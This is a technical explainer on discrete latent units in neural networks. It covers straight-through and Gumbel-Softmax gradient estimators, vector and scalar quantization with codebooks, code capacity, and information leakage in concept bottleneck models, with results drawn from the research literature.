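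The idea is older than the Gumbel-Softmax. Gourevitch and colleagues trace it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and a 2013 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The plain straight-through estimator sends the gradient back through the probabilities themselves, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the example, whatever the noise was. (Models with codebooks commonly use a similar rule, with a whole vector in place of the one-hot value.)

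The decoder receives only one-hot vectors during training, so a straight-through unit can't pass it extra information. However, the gradient no longer matches the loss. Backpropagation measures the slope of the loss at the chosen corner of the simplex and treats the loss as if it continued in a straight line to the other corners. Gourevitch and colleagues note that the plain version is unbiased if the loss is linear, but the loss of a neural network almost never is. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) write in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* that nobody has shown straight-through estimators to be unbiased for any objective, whereas the relaxed estimator is unbiased for the relaxed objective.

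### The first comparisons

Jang and colleagues compared seven estimators on MNIST, using models with ten-way units. The numbers are test losses in nats, so lower is better. DARN is a score-function estimator with a linear baseline like MuProp's, but it omits a correction, which makes it biased for most losses. The slope-annealed estimator is a straight-through method that sharpens its substitute function during training.

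| Estimator | VAE | Predicting the bottom half of a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 110.6 | 73.1 |
| DARN | 128.8 | 67.9 |
| MuProp | 107.0 | 63.0 |
| Straight-through | 110.9 | 61.8 |
| Slope-annealed straight-through | 107.8 | 61.1 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 107.8 | 59.7 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 101.5 | 59.0 |

The relaxed Gumbel-Softmax did best on both tasks. Jang and colleagues write that the straight-through version outperforms the other estimators for categorical VAEs, but in their own table it does worse than MuProp and ties with the slope-annealed method, which uses no Gumbel noise in its gradient. The large gain on the VAE therefore seems to have come from letting the decoder train on soft values. Keeping the units discrete during training made the result 6.3 nats worse. The table gives only one number per method and doesn't show how much the results vary between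 runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

Maddison and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing their relaxation with score-function estimators that have strong baselines, and got mixed results. With two layers of 200 two-way units and a linear map between layers, NVIL reached a lower test loss on MNIST than the relaxation, 92.9 to 102.1. When small neural networks replaced the linear maps, the relaxation did slightly better, 87.9 to 88.4. They describe the two approaches as competitive and claim as their method's main advantage that standard software can run it without special handling.

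### Reducing the variance

Later researchers have tried to improve the straight-through estimators without running the decoder more than once per draw. Paulus and colleagues start from the observation that many different noise vectors lead to the same one-hot value. In the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, the loss depends only on that value, but the gradient also depends on which noise vector produced it. This adds variance for no benefit. Their estimator, Gumbel-Rao, averages the backward pass over many noise vectors that would all have picked the same value. (The name refers to Rao-Blackwellization, a general method of reducing variance by averaging over irrelevant randomness.)

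The race gives an easy way to sample such noise vectors. The winning time has the same distribution whoever wins, so we can draw it regardless of who won. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so each loser's remaining time after the winner finishes is a fresh exponential draw at its own rate. Adding the winning time gives the loser's total time, and taking −log of all the times gives the noisy log-probabilities.

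Gumbel-Rao has the same average as the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, and so the same bias, but its variance is never higher. The gain is limited, however. If B is the number of independent draws in a batch and K here is the number of noise vectors per draw, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{variance due to the noise, given the value}}{BK} + \frac{\text{variance due to the value}}{B}$$

Increasing K reduces only the first term, while a larger batch reduces both. Paulus and colleagues therefore expected the method to help most with small batches, and their experiments confirmed this. The method also helped at low temperatures, where the first term is large. This makes training at a lower temperature practical, which reduces bias as well.

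### Reducing the bias

ReinMax, which Liyuan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the bias of the plain straight-through estimator. The true gradient depends on differences in loss between pairs of values, f(i) − f(j). The straight-through estimator approximates each difference using the slope at one end, while ReinMax uses the average of the slopes at both ends.

Suppose the loss along the line between two corners is x², with x running from 0 to 1. The loss then changes by 1. Its slope is 0 at the start and 2 at the end, so a method that uses one slope estimates the change as 0 or 2, while the average of the two slopes gives the correct value. Gourevitch and colleagues show that ReinMax is unbiased for every quadratic loss. Averaging overestimates the change for x³, where the slopes are 0 and 3, giving 1.5 when the true change is 1.

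Wang and Bui (2026) argue in *Beyond ReinMax* that this approach would be hard to improve much. Averaging two slopes is the trapezoidal rule for estimating the area under a curve. A more accurate rule, such as Simpson's, needs the slope at the midpoint, which is not a valid one-hot value. Another option is to use second derivatives, but these take too much computation for large networks.

ReinMax has lower bias than the plain straight-through estimator but higher variance. In a small VAE with four eight-way units, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They propose two variants that use Gumbel-Rao's averaging to reduce the variance. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisiest part of ReinMax with the Gumbel-Rao estimate, which adds some bias. ReinMax-CV uses the same estimate as a control variate, a correction that should in theory cancel noise without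 changing the average.

### Recent comparisons disagree

Wang and Bui trained VAEs on MNIST with each of these estimators. The table shows test losses for three of their six settings, where lower is better.

| Estimator | 4 units with 8 values | 30 units with 10 values | 8 units with 64 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.0 | 136.5 | 115.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 128.7 | 101.7 | 106.0 |
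| Gumbel-Rao | 127.6 | 104.0 | 113.7 |
| ReinMax | 127.3 | 100.8 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.6 | 101.0 | 102.8 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.6 | 100.5 | 103.0 |

The plain straight-through estimator was far behind in every setting, and the three ReinMax methods were within a nat of each other. ReinMax-Rao, the variant with the lowest variance, did best in the two settings where units had the most possible values. The comparison omits the score-function estimator and the fully relaxed Gumbel-Softmax, which did best in the 2016 comparison, so it doesn't show whether straight-through methods now match relaxed ones.

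In theory, Gumbel-Rao should give better gradients than the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax at the same temperature, but surprisingly it did worse in four of the six settings. One possible reason is that Wang and Bui skipped part of the derivative, as they found public implementations do. The guarantee that Paulus and colleagues proved doesn't cover this shortcut. Paulus and colleagues also expect the extra sampling to take negligible compute compared with running a large network, while Wang and Bui say it makes training around three times slower.

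Gourevitch and colleagues tested the estimators and ReDGE, their own method that uses Gaussian noise, on tasks other than training VAEs. In one task, a model filled in the blank cells of Sudoku puzzles, and at each step they used gradients to adjust its digit probabilities so that fewer cells broke the rules. Starting from a barely trained model that solved about 1% of puzzles, ReDGE raised the rate to 89%. The best of the older estimators reached the mid-80s, and the plain straight-through estimator did much worse. When they dropped the model and optimised the digit probabilities from scratch, the best estimators solved well over 90% of puzzles, but ReDGE and the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax did worse.

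The ranking changed again when the task was to steer an image generator towards a text prompt. Each image consisted of 576 units, each with 16,384 possible values. The plain straight-through estimator was among the best, roughly level with ReDGE, and ReinMax was the worst by a clear margin.

The shape of the loss may explain part of this. The Sudoku penalty is a sum of squares, so ReinMax is unbiased for it. The image score comes from passing the units through a decoder and then a second network that compares the image with the prompt, and averaging two slopes isn't guaranteed to be accurate for such a function. ReinMax's high variance may also have hurt it more because there were so many possible values. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a ranking from MNIST can reverse on another task.

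### Changing how scores become probabilities

All of these methods keep the softmax at the end of the encoder, which turns scores into probabilities. (This is separate from the softmax with a temperature, which turns noisy log-probabilities into a relaxed unit.) *Beyond Softmax* (Manenti and Alippi, 2026) replaces the encoder's softmax with catnat, a tree of two-way choices. For a four-way unit, one score sets the probability of going left or right at the first fork, and two more scores do the same at the next two forks. The probability of each value is the product of the probabilities along its path.

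Their argument for the tree uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the scores. With a softmax, the entry for two different scores i and j is −π_iπ_j, so the scores interact. Raising the score for "7" lowers the probability of every other digit. In the tree, each score only shifts probability between the two branches at its own fork, and the entries for different scores are zero. This should let gradient descent take a more direct path. The benefit is partial because the scores come from a network whose parameters can still interact.

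A tree can work with any of the estimators above. Manenti and Alippi combined it with the Gumbel-Softmax in VAEs that had 10, 20 or 30 units with 8, 16 or 32 values each. The better of their two versions of the tree beat the softmax in all nine settings on MNIST, by 0.3 to 2.0 nats, though the smallest gains are within the reported variation between runs. For any number of units, the gain was largest with 32 values. On a black-and-white version of MNIST, the gains were 1.1 to 3.0 nats. They also tried the tree on two Atari games, where the categorical choice is the player's next action. Average scores were higher with the tree in both games, but the ranges overlapped.

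## How do codebooks and quantizers work?

A categorical unit on its own is only a position in a one-hot vector, and the decoder learns how to use each position. A codebook gives each position its own vector. The best-known model with a codebook is the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Its encoder outputs a continuous vector instead of a set of probabilities, and the model replaces that vector with the nearest one in the learned codebook. Replacing a continuous value or vector with the nearest member of a finite set is called quantization.

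### From image to code and back

A VQ-VAE processes an image x in four steps:

1. The encoder turns x into a vector z_e(x).
2. The model measures the distance from z_e(x) to each of the K vectors in the codebook, e_1 to e_K, and picks the nearest. Its index k is the discrete latent.
3. The decoder receives the chosen vector e_k, also written z_q(x), and reconstructs the image from it.
4. In the backward pass, the model copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output, a straight-through estimator for whole vectors.

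In practice, the encoder outputs many vectors per image. For 128-by-128-pixel photographs, van den Oord and colleagues used a 32-by-32 grid of vectors and a codebook of 512 vectors.

The copied gradient is slightly wrong because the decoder computed it at e_k and the encoder applies it at z_e(x). Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* that, for a smooth loss, this error shrinks as the two vectors get closer. Their main measure of a quantizer is the average squared distance between these vectors, called the distortion.

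Training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = -\log p(x|z_q(x)) + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient operator, which leaves its argument unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. It can't train the codebook, because the copied gradient bypasses it. The second term, the codebook loss, trains the codebook by moving the chosen code towards the encoder's vector, which the stop-gradient holds fixed. In the third term, the commitment loss, the stop-gradient holds the code fixed instead, so the encoder's vector moves towards the code. Without this term, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codebook could follow.

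If we removed both stop-gradients, the last two terms would merge into (1 + β)‖z_e(x) − e_k‖², which would pull the code and the encoder's output toward each other equally strongly. The stop-gradients let the designer set the strength of each pull separately. Van den Oord and colleagues used β = 0.25 and found that results did not vary for values from 0.1 to 2.

The VQ-VAE training loss omits the Kullback–Leibler penalty of an ordinary VAE because the penalty would be constant. The encoder always picks one code with certainty, so under a uniform prior over K codes the penalty is log K for every image. The encoder therefore can't lower it by making the latent less informative, as it can with a Gaussian latent. This mattered to van den Oord and colleagues, who wanted to prevent powerful decoders from ignoring the latents.

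### An example with three codes

Suppose the codebook contains e_1 = (0, 0), e_2 = (2, 0) and e_3 = (0, 2), and the encoder outputs (1.4, 0.6). The squared distances to the three codes are 2.32, 0.72 and 3.92, so the model picks e_2 and the decoder receives (2, 0). The codebook loss is 0.72, and the commitment loss is a quarter of that, 0.18.

Now suppose the gradient of the reconstruction loss at the decoder's input is (6, 0), which means that a smaller first coordinate would help. Take a learning rate of 0.1, and pretend that the encoder's output can move directly. (Really, training changes the encoder's parameters.)

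- The codebook loss moves e_2 from (2, 0) to (1.88, 0.12).
- The copied gradient moves the encoder's output by (−0.6, 0), and the commitment loss moves it by (0.03, −0.03). It ends up at (0.83, 0.57).

The squared distance is now 1.01 to the first code and 1.31 to the second, so the quantizer will assign the first code to the same image next time. The discrete choice changed even though no gradient passed through it.

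### Codebook collapse

Neither e_1 nor e_3 moved in this example, because the loss involves only the chosen code. e_3 stays where it started if no encoder output is ever closest to it. When this happens to most codes, it is called codebook collapse.

Each code covers the region of space closer to it than to any other code, and the training rule does not ensure that every region contains data. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) points out that a large codebook has more regions, so some are bound to stay empty. The encoder also changes throughout training, which can leave unchosen codes even further from its outputs.

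*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a codebook can go unused. One model, which estimated depth in photographs, used 99% of its 4,096 codes when a procedure for rescuing unused codes was running, but only 0.78%, or about 32 codes, without it. That drop reduces the most information each choice of code can carry from 12 bits to five. In a separate experiment on image generation, the model used less than half of its codes once the codebook had more than 2,048 entries, even with an extra loss term that rewarded using the codes evenly.

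Researchers have tried many remedies:

- **Splitting.** The depth model's rescue procedure replaces unused codes with noisy copies of the most popular ones.
- **Resetting.** Another approach moves unused codes to where the encoder's recent outputs are. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that this improved reconstruction, and that shortening the code vectors from 64 numbers to 16, with more codes to compensate, improved it further.
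- **Averaging.** Instead of using the codebook loss, the model can set each code to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. Takida, Ikemiya and colleagues (2024) list this among the usual remedies in *HQ-VAE*, though it does nothing for a code with no outputs to average.
- **Random choice.** Takida and colleagues themselves pick codes at random during training, favouring nearby ones. The randomness fades as training proceeds.
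- **Moving the whole codebook.** Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) propose two methods in *Beyond Stationarity* that also update the unchosen codes as the encoder changes. Both reached nearly complete usage on photographs of faces.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a quantizer with the lowest possible distortion uses every code, but that using every code doesn't guarantee the lowest distortion. For example, assigning images to 512 codes at random would use all of them but convey nothing about the images.

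### Quantizing one coordinate at a time

Finite scalar quantization (FSQ), the method that Mentzer and colleagues proposed, avoids collapse by having no learned codebook. The encoder outputs a short vector, usually with fewer than ten coordinates. FSQ squeezes each coordinate into a fixed range and rounds it to a whole number. For an odd number of levels L, the rule is

$$\hat{z}_i = \mathrm{round}\left(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh(z_i)\right)$$

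With L = 3, each coordinate becomes −1, 0 or 1. If the encoder outputs (0.3, −1.2, 2.0), tanh gives about (0.29, −0.83, 0.96), which rounds to (0, −1, 1). Three coordinates with three levels each allow 27 codes. The gradient skips the rounding step as it skips the choice of code in a VQ-VAE, but FSQ needs neither a codebook loss nor a commitment loss. The levels can't drift away from the data because they are fixed, and the reconstruction loss pushes the encoder to spread its outputs over them. Most of the FSQ models used close to 100% of their codes.

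FSQ did about as well as a learned codebook on image generation, depth estimation and two other vision tasks. It was slightly worse at small codebook sizes and better at large ones. This is a little surprising, because a learned codebook could in principle place its vectors on the same grid and do at least as well as FSQ at the same size. Mentzer and colleagues attribute the result to codebooks being hard to train. Fang and colleagues support this explanation. They compared newer training methods on the same encoder outputs with the same number of bits, and learned codebooks had the lowest distortion.

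*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) introduces latent quantization, which also treats each coordinate separately but learns the levels. Each coordinate has its own list of ten numbers, and the model replaces the coordinate's value with the nearest number on that list. The model learns the lists using the same two extra losses as a VQ-VAE's codebook, at much lower weights.

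The grid makes the codes share parameters. A codebook needs 25 separate vectors, or 50 numbers, to define 25 codes in two dimensions, while latent quantization needs two lists of five, or ten numbers. Changing one number on a list moves all five codes that contain it, whereas the codes in a codebook can move independently. Hsu and colleagues hoped that reusing so few values would push the decoder to give each one a consistent meaning. They also used unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours simple mappings, and found that the combination separated known factors better than the continuous autoencoders they tested.

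### Order among values

The numbering of a codebook is arbitrary, so code 200 needn't resemble code 201 more than it resembles code 9. The numbers don't show the distances between the vectors they stand for. In FSQ and latent quantization, however, each coordinate is a quantity, so 0 lies between −1 and 1.

This order is easy to lose because programs often convert an FSQ code into a single whole number so that a language model can predict it. In the standard numbering for the 27-code example, (0, −1, 1) becomes 19. Raising the first coordinate by one gives 20, but lowering the third by one gives 10. Anyone interpreting the code should therefore look at the coordinates.

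In *Finite Scalar Quantization Enables Redundant and Transmission-Robust Neural Audio Compression*, Julian, Beeson and colleagues (2025) trained a small encoder to imitate the one in NeuCodec, their speech compression model, while keeping the decoder fixed. Speech from the two encoders sounded similar in quality, but only 2% of the codes matched. The codes' individual coordinates matched 53% of the time, and 93% were within one level of each other.

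The 93% figure is less impressive than it looks. NeuCodec has eight coordinates and 65,536 codes, so each coordinate has four levels if they all have the same number. Two levels picked at random would then be within one step of each other 62.5% of the time. The small encoder was also trained to match the original's outputs before rounding, so some agreement was guaranteed. Still, the result is a reason not to name whole codes, because a code's name would rarely carry over to the other encoder, while a description of a coordinate might.

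Ordered codes can also mislead when they encode a feature, such as digit identity, that has no natural order. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the lack of order in categorical codes as an advantage, because each code can then represent a feature independently of the others.

### How much a discrete code can carry

A choice among K codes carries at most log₂ K bits, and T such choices carry at most T log₂ K. One choice from 512 codes carries up to 9 bits. The 20 ten-way units that Jang and colleagues used on MNIST carry up to 20 × log₂ 10, or about 66 bits, which is more than the 64 bits of a double-precision number.

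*BitDance* (Ai, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator whose largest codes each consist of 256 binary values. Each value is the sign of the corresponding encoder coordinate.

| Code | Possible states | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from 512 codes | 512 | 9 |
| Three choices from 512 codes | about 134 million | 27 |
| 20 ten-way units | 10²⁰ | 66 |
| One BitDance code with 256 binary values | about 10⁷⁷ | 256 |
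| A 32-by-32 grid of choices from 512 codes | 2⁹²¹⁶ | 9,216 |

A discrete code can be very large. BitDance represents a 256-by-256 image with 64 of its largest codes, or 16,384 bits in total. At that size, it reconstructed images slightly more accurately than the continuous autoencoders in the same comparison. Judging what such a code leaves out therefore requires knowing how many bits it has, not just that it is discrete.

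These figures are upper limits, and a model may use much less. Kaiser and Bengio (2018), in *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models*, gave a language model a compressed version of the text it was about to predict, with one 16-bit symbol for every eight words or word pieces, or two bits per word. The symbols reduced the model's uncertainty by 1.1 bits per word, or 55% of the capacity. When they produced the symbols with a Gumbel-Softmax instead, the figure was 12%, although they warn that this result depends heavily on tuning.

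The limits also apply only if the values are truly discrete. Van den Oord and colleagues tried training with a soft version of the codebook that gradually hardened, but the decoder learned to recover the continuous vector from the soft mixture, so no quantization took place.

### Whether one code has one meaning

Van den Oord and colleagues took a speech model with a 128-entry codebook and labeled each code with the phoneme (a basic speech sound) that most often accompanied it. These labels were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes, so the codes carry information about phonemes, which the model learned without phoneme labels. There is no comparable figure for continuous latents, so the result doesn't show that discreteness helped.

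A label can fail when a code's meaning depends on its neighbours. Kaiser and Bengio tested this by editing the symbols and decoding the result. In one case, repeating a symbol made the model repeat "EUR 50.00 per night". When they put a different symbol in front and repeated the same symbol's neighbour, the model instead repeated a phrase about large suites. They concluded that a symbol's meaning can depend on the symbols before it.

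In a second model, the encoder for each symbol could see only the eight characters that symbol stood for. The same symbol then produced "gallery" in three different sentences. Both models used discrete symbols, so discreteness alone doesn't explain the stable meaning. Restricting what the encoder could see probably helped, but the first model also compressed 32 characters into each symbol instead of eight, and the evidence is a handful of examples.

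In a small study of images, Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that any particular code stood for a fixed visual concept, either with a codebook or with FSQ. They note that researchers commonly describe codebook entries as semantically meaningful. Images decoded from randomly drawn codes looked like a "soup of patches", and Mentzer and colleagues suggest that what appears in an image depends on combinations of codes and on the decoder.

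### What people use these designs for

Most systems that use these designs in 2025 and 2026 compress or generate data. Image generators that work like language models need a finite vocabulary to predict from, and they commonly get it from a codebook, according to *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026). *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys such methods and lists compatibility with language models and more efficient computation as their main benefits. It says only in passing that vector quantization enables "compact and interpretable modeling".

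Many audio models use residual vector quantization, which applies several codebooks in turn. The quantizer picks the code in the first codebook nearest to the encoder's vector, then picks a code from the second for the remaining error, and so on. The decoder receives the sum of these codes. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) describes the purpose as compression at low bitrates that preserves perceived quality. The later codes are hard to interpret on their own because each one corrects the error left by the earlier codes.

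| Design | What the model chooses | Are the values ordered? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization | One vector from a learned list | No | Image generation, input to language models |
| Residual vector quantization | One vector from each of several lists | No | Audio compression |
| Finite scalar quantization | A fixed level for each coordinate | Yes | Audio compression, speech generation |
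| Binary quantization | A sign for each coordinate | Only two values | Image generation |
| Latent quantization | A learned level for each coordinate | Yes | Disentangled, human-interpretable latents |

Of these methods, only latent quantization was designed with human interpretation as a goal. Ai and colleagues chose binary codes because a model that generates an image piece by piece can accumulate small errors, and rounding each prediction to exactly −1 or 1 helps prevent this.

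The pursuit of better images has also led to larger codebooks, whose codes are harder to list. The codebook in the 2017 VQ-VAE had 512 entries. The image models that Ai and colleagues compare with their own have codebooks of 8,192 to 2³² entries. *UniWeTok* (2026), a binary tokenizer for a multimodal language model, has 2¹²⁸ possible codes. With that many codes, any interpretation would have to start from the individual binary values, which aren't independent of each other. When Ai and colleagues had their generator predict each one separately, the images got worse.

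## Does sharpening a soft unit make it easier to interpret?

A unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 can look almost discrete and still leak, meaning that it carries information its name doesn't cover. If the unit stands for "has fur", people read 0.9 as yes and 0.1 as no, and pay little attention to the exact value, but the rest of the model can still use that value. For example, activations of 0.51 and 0.59 both round to "present", yet a later layer can subtract 0.55 and multiply by a large weight, which turns them into strong signals with opposite signs.

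One possible remedy is to sharpen the unit by pushing its values towards 0 and 1. The table shows how the two activations change when we divide the unit's score by a temperature before the sigmoid function (a softmax for two options) turns it into a probability.

| Temperature | 0.51 becomes | 0.59 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

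At a temperature of 0.1, the two values are almost five times as far apart as they were at the start, so a later layer can tell them apart more easily. At 0.01 they are close together again, but the value that started at 0.59 is still higher than the one that started at 0.51. A precise enough layer could detect the difference unless the values are rounded, which makes them identical.

### Soft in training, hard in testing

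*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how a model could exploit such differences. One network takes a picture of an animal and outputs probabilities for "fur" and "tail". A second network uses those two numbers to tell cats from dogs. Both animals have both features, so the concepts alone can't separate them, but the first network can give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for cats and do the reverse for dogs.

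Suppose cats get 0.59 for fur and 0.51 for tail, and dogs get the reverse. If the second network multiplies the difference by 100, its score is +8 for cats and −8 for dogs, and a sigmoid turns these into a 99.97% and a 0.03% probability of "cat". If we round the concepts, every animal becomes (1, 1), so the difference is zero and the model gives each one a 50% chance of being a cat. Accuracy falls from perfect to chance even though all the rounded concepts are correct.

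Training the two networks together favours this kind of code. Slightly distorting the concept probabilities makes the concept predictions a little worse but the label predictions much better.

The noise in a Gumbel-Softmax unit makes leakage harder. In a two-way unit, it adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.8 to the gap between the two log-probabilities, while the gaps for probabilities of 0.51 and 0.59 differ by only 0.32. An encoder can still send a graded signal by using larger gaps, such as 0, 6 and 12. At a temperature of 10, these typically produce outputs of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.77, which a decoder can usually tell apart. At a temperature of 0.1, the gaps of 6 and 12 both produce 1 to many decimal places, so the decoder receives little more than a yes or no.

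This would explain why Maddison and colleagues' models did worse after rounding if trained at too high a temperature. Similarly, when van den Oord and colleagues tried a soft codebook, the decoder learned to recover the continuous vector.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models allow a fairly direct comparison of soft and hard units. They predict a set of named concepts from the input, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predict a label, such as its species, from the concepts alone. People name the concepts and label them in the training data. A soft model passes the concept probabilities to the label predictor, while a hard model passes only zeros and ones. Both use the same names, so the comparison is about how completely those names describe the label predictor's input.

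Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that soft concepts can leak information about the label even when nothing in training encourages it. They trained a concept predictor, then fitted a label predictor to its outputs. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from their MNIST images, so the correct answer was always no. The label was whether the digit was odd or even, with equal numbers of each. The label predictor should have been no more than 50% accurate, but it reached 69%.

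This happens because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it reflects the image's shape even when the answer never changes. The output for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. If the concept predictor had learned its task, rounding would have turned almost every image into (no, no) and stopped this leak.

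Mahinpei and colleagues also compared soft and hard versions of concepts that had no meaning. They drew random cuts through the space of possible images and defined each concept by which side of a cut an image fell on. The task was again to predict whether a digit was odd or even, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
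|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft concepts always did better, and their advantage grew from 3.4 points with one concept to 14.1 points with 100. But the hard concepts also contained a good deal of information about the images. Each one carries at most one bit, with no decimal values to leak more, but many of them together narrow down the image fairly well.

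More varied hard concepts could probably have revealed more than the plateau near 78% suggests. Mahinpei and colleagues drew all the coefficients of their cuts from between 0 and 1, so each concept roughly indicated how much ink the image contains, and a hundred such concepts mostly repeat the same information.

In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft concepts gave high accuracy on two artificial datasets even though the concepts carried no information about the label. Hard concepts reduced accuracy to about 50%, as they should. The random cuts gave a different result because their yes-or-no values were related to the label. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts this as leakage too, since irrelevant hard concepts can pass on information the designer didn't intend. Rounding can't prevent that, because the information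 is in the pattern of answers.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues suggests that squashing a unit's output reduces leakage less than rounding it does. Their artificial data had two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, unbounded soft outputs with 95.9%, and outputs squashed between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid with 89.5%. So the squashed outputs still leaked, though less. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the sigmoid distorting the data in a way that makes the label harder to learn, so the information may still be there.

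### Accuracy and corrections

Havasi and colleagues tested soft and hard models on two larger tasks. One was to predict a patient's early warning score from hospital records, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The other was to predict the species of a bird in a photograph, using 112 concepts. In the table, "concepts" is the percentage of examples for which the model got every concept right.

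| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

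In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor. In joint training, both predictors learn together, and λ is the weight on the concept loss.

At λ = 0.01, the bird model got all 112 concepts right for one photograph in a thousand but named the species correctly 82.1% of the time. The concept measure is strict because one wrong concept makes the whole photograph count as wrong. If errors were independent, even a model that got each concept right 94% of the time would get all 112 right for only about 0.1% of photographs.

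The hospital task gives the fairer comparison because all the models used the same type of label predictor. The plain hard model had the same concept accuracy as three of the soft models, but its label accuracy was 1.0 point lower than the sequentially trained model's and 1.4 points lower than the best jointly trained model's. It had higher concept accuracy only than jointly trained models that gave the concepts little weight in training.

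On the bird task, the hard model's concept accuracy was about 20 points higher than that of most soft models. Havasi and colleagues blame leakage for the soft models' poor concepts, but leakage can't explain the gap between the hard model and the independent soft model, because both concept predictors are trained on the same objective, without influence from the label. But the hard model was trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, which may account for much of the gap. The label accuracies aren't directly comparable either, since the soft models had a linear label predictor and the hard ones had a two-layer network.

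The hard and soft models differed most clearly when Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, as a doctor might correct a model that had missed a fever. These corrections should improve predictions, and they did for the hard models, but the sequential and joint soft models got worse. These soft models still made mistakes about the label when every concept was correct, because the corrections had erased the information in the decimals, as rounding did in the cats and dogs example.

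The independent soft model also improved when researchers corrected its concepts. Its units were as soft as those of the other models, but its label predictor was trained on true zeros and ones, so it could not have learned to use the values between them. The values used to train the label predictor therefore seem to matter more than whether the units are soft when people use the model.

Havasi and colleagues' hard models also use the probabilities. They sample many sets of yes-or-no concepts, predict the label from each set and average the results. A concept with a probability of 0.59 is present in about 59% of the samples and one with 0.51 in about 51%, so the difference still affects the answer. But it can only act as uncertainty about the concept, because the label predictor never receives the probability itself.

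### What hard units cost

Hard models usually predict labels less accurately than soft ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes this to the two networks not being able to exchange information when they are trained independently. Havasi and colleagues found two more specific causes and a partial fix for each.

One cause is that the concept predictor treats the concepts as independent. An animal can have fur or scales but not both. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5 and draws them separately, a quarter of the draws have both and another quarter have neither. A soft label predictor can learn what a pair of 0.5s means, but a hard one gets one of these misleading combinations in half of the draws. The autoregressive model in the table predicts each concept in turn, taking the earlier ones into account. It had the best concept accuracy on both tasks, and its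 label accuracy was the highest on the hospital task and within a point of the best on birds. At least in these tests, much of the lost accuracy came from how the model predicted the concepts, and it could be recovered without making them soft. The autoregressive model was slower to train, however, and each pass through the hospital data took about six times as long.

The other cause is that the named concepts may leave out something the label depends on. To address this, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed on-or-off units, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for birds. When they trained models on only some of the concepts, the side channel closed the gap with soft models.

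The missing information then sits in separate units instead of in the decimals of the named ones. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may be able to interpret the new units. But they can estimate how much the named concepts leave out by averaging over the side channel and measuring how much worse the predictions get. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that side channels sacrifice interpretability and the ability to correct the model. Havasi and colleagues' results suggest that the model can still be corrected, since corrections worked as well with a side channel as without one on the hospital task, and nearly as well on birds.

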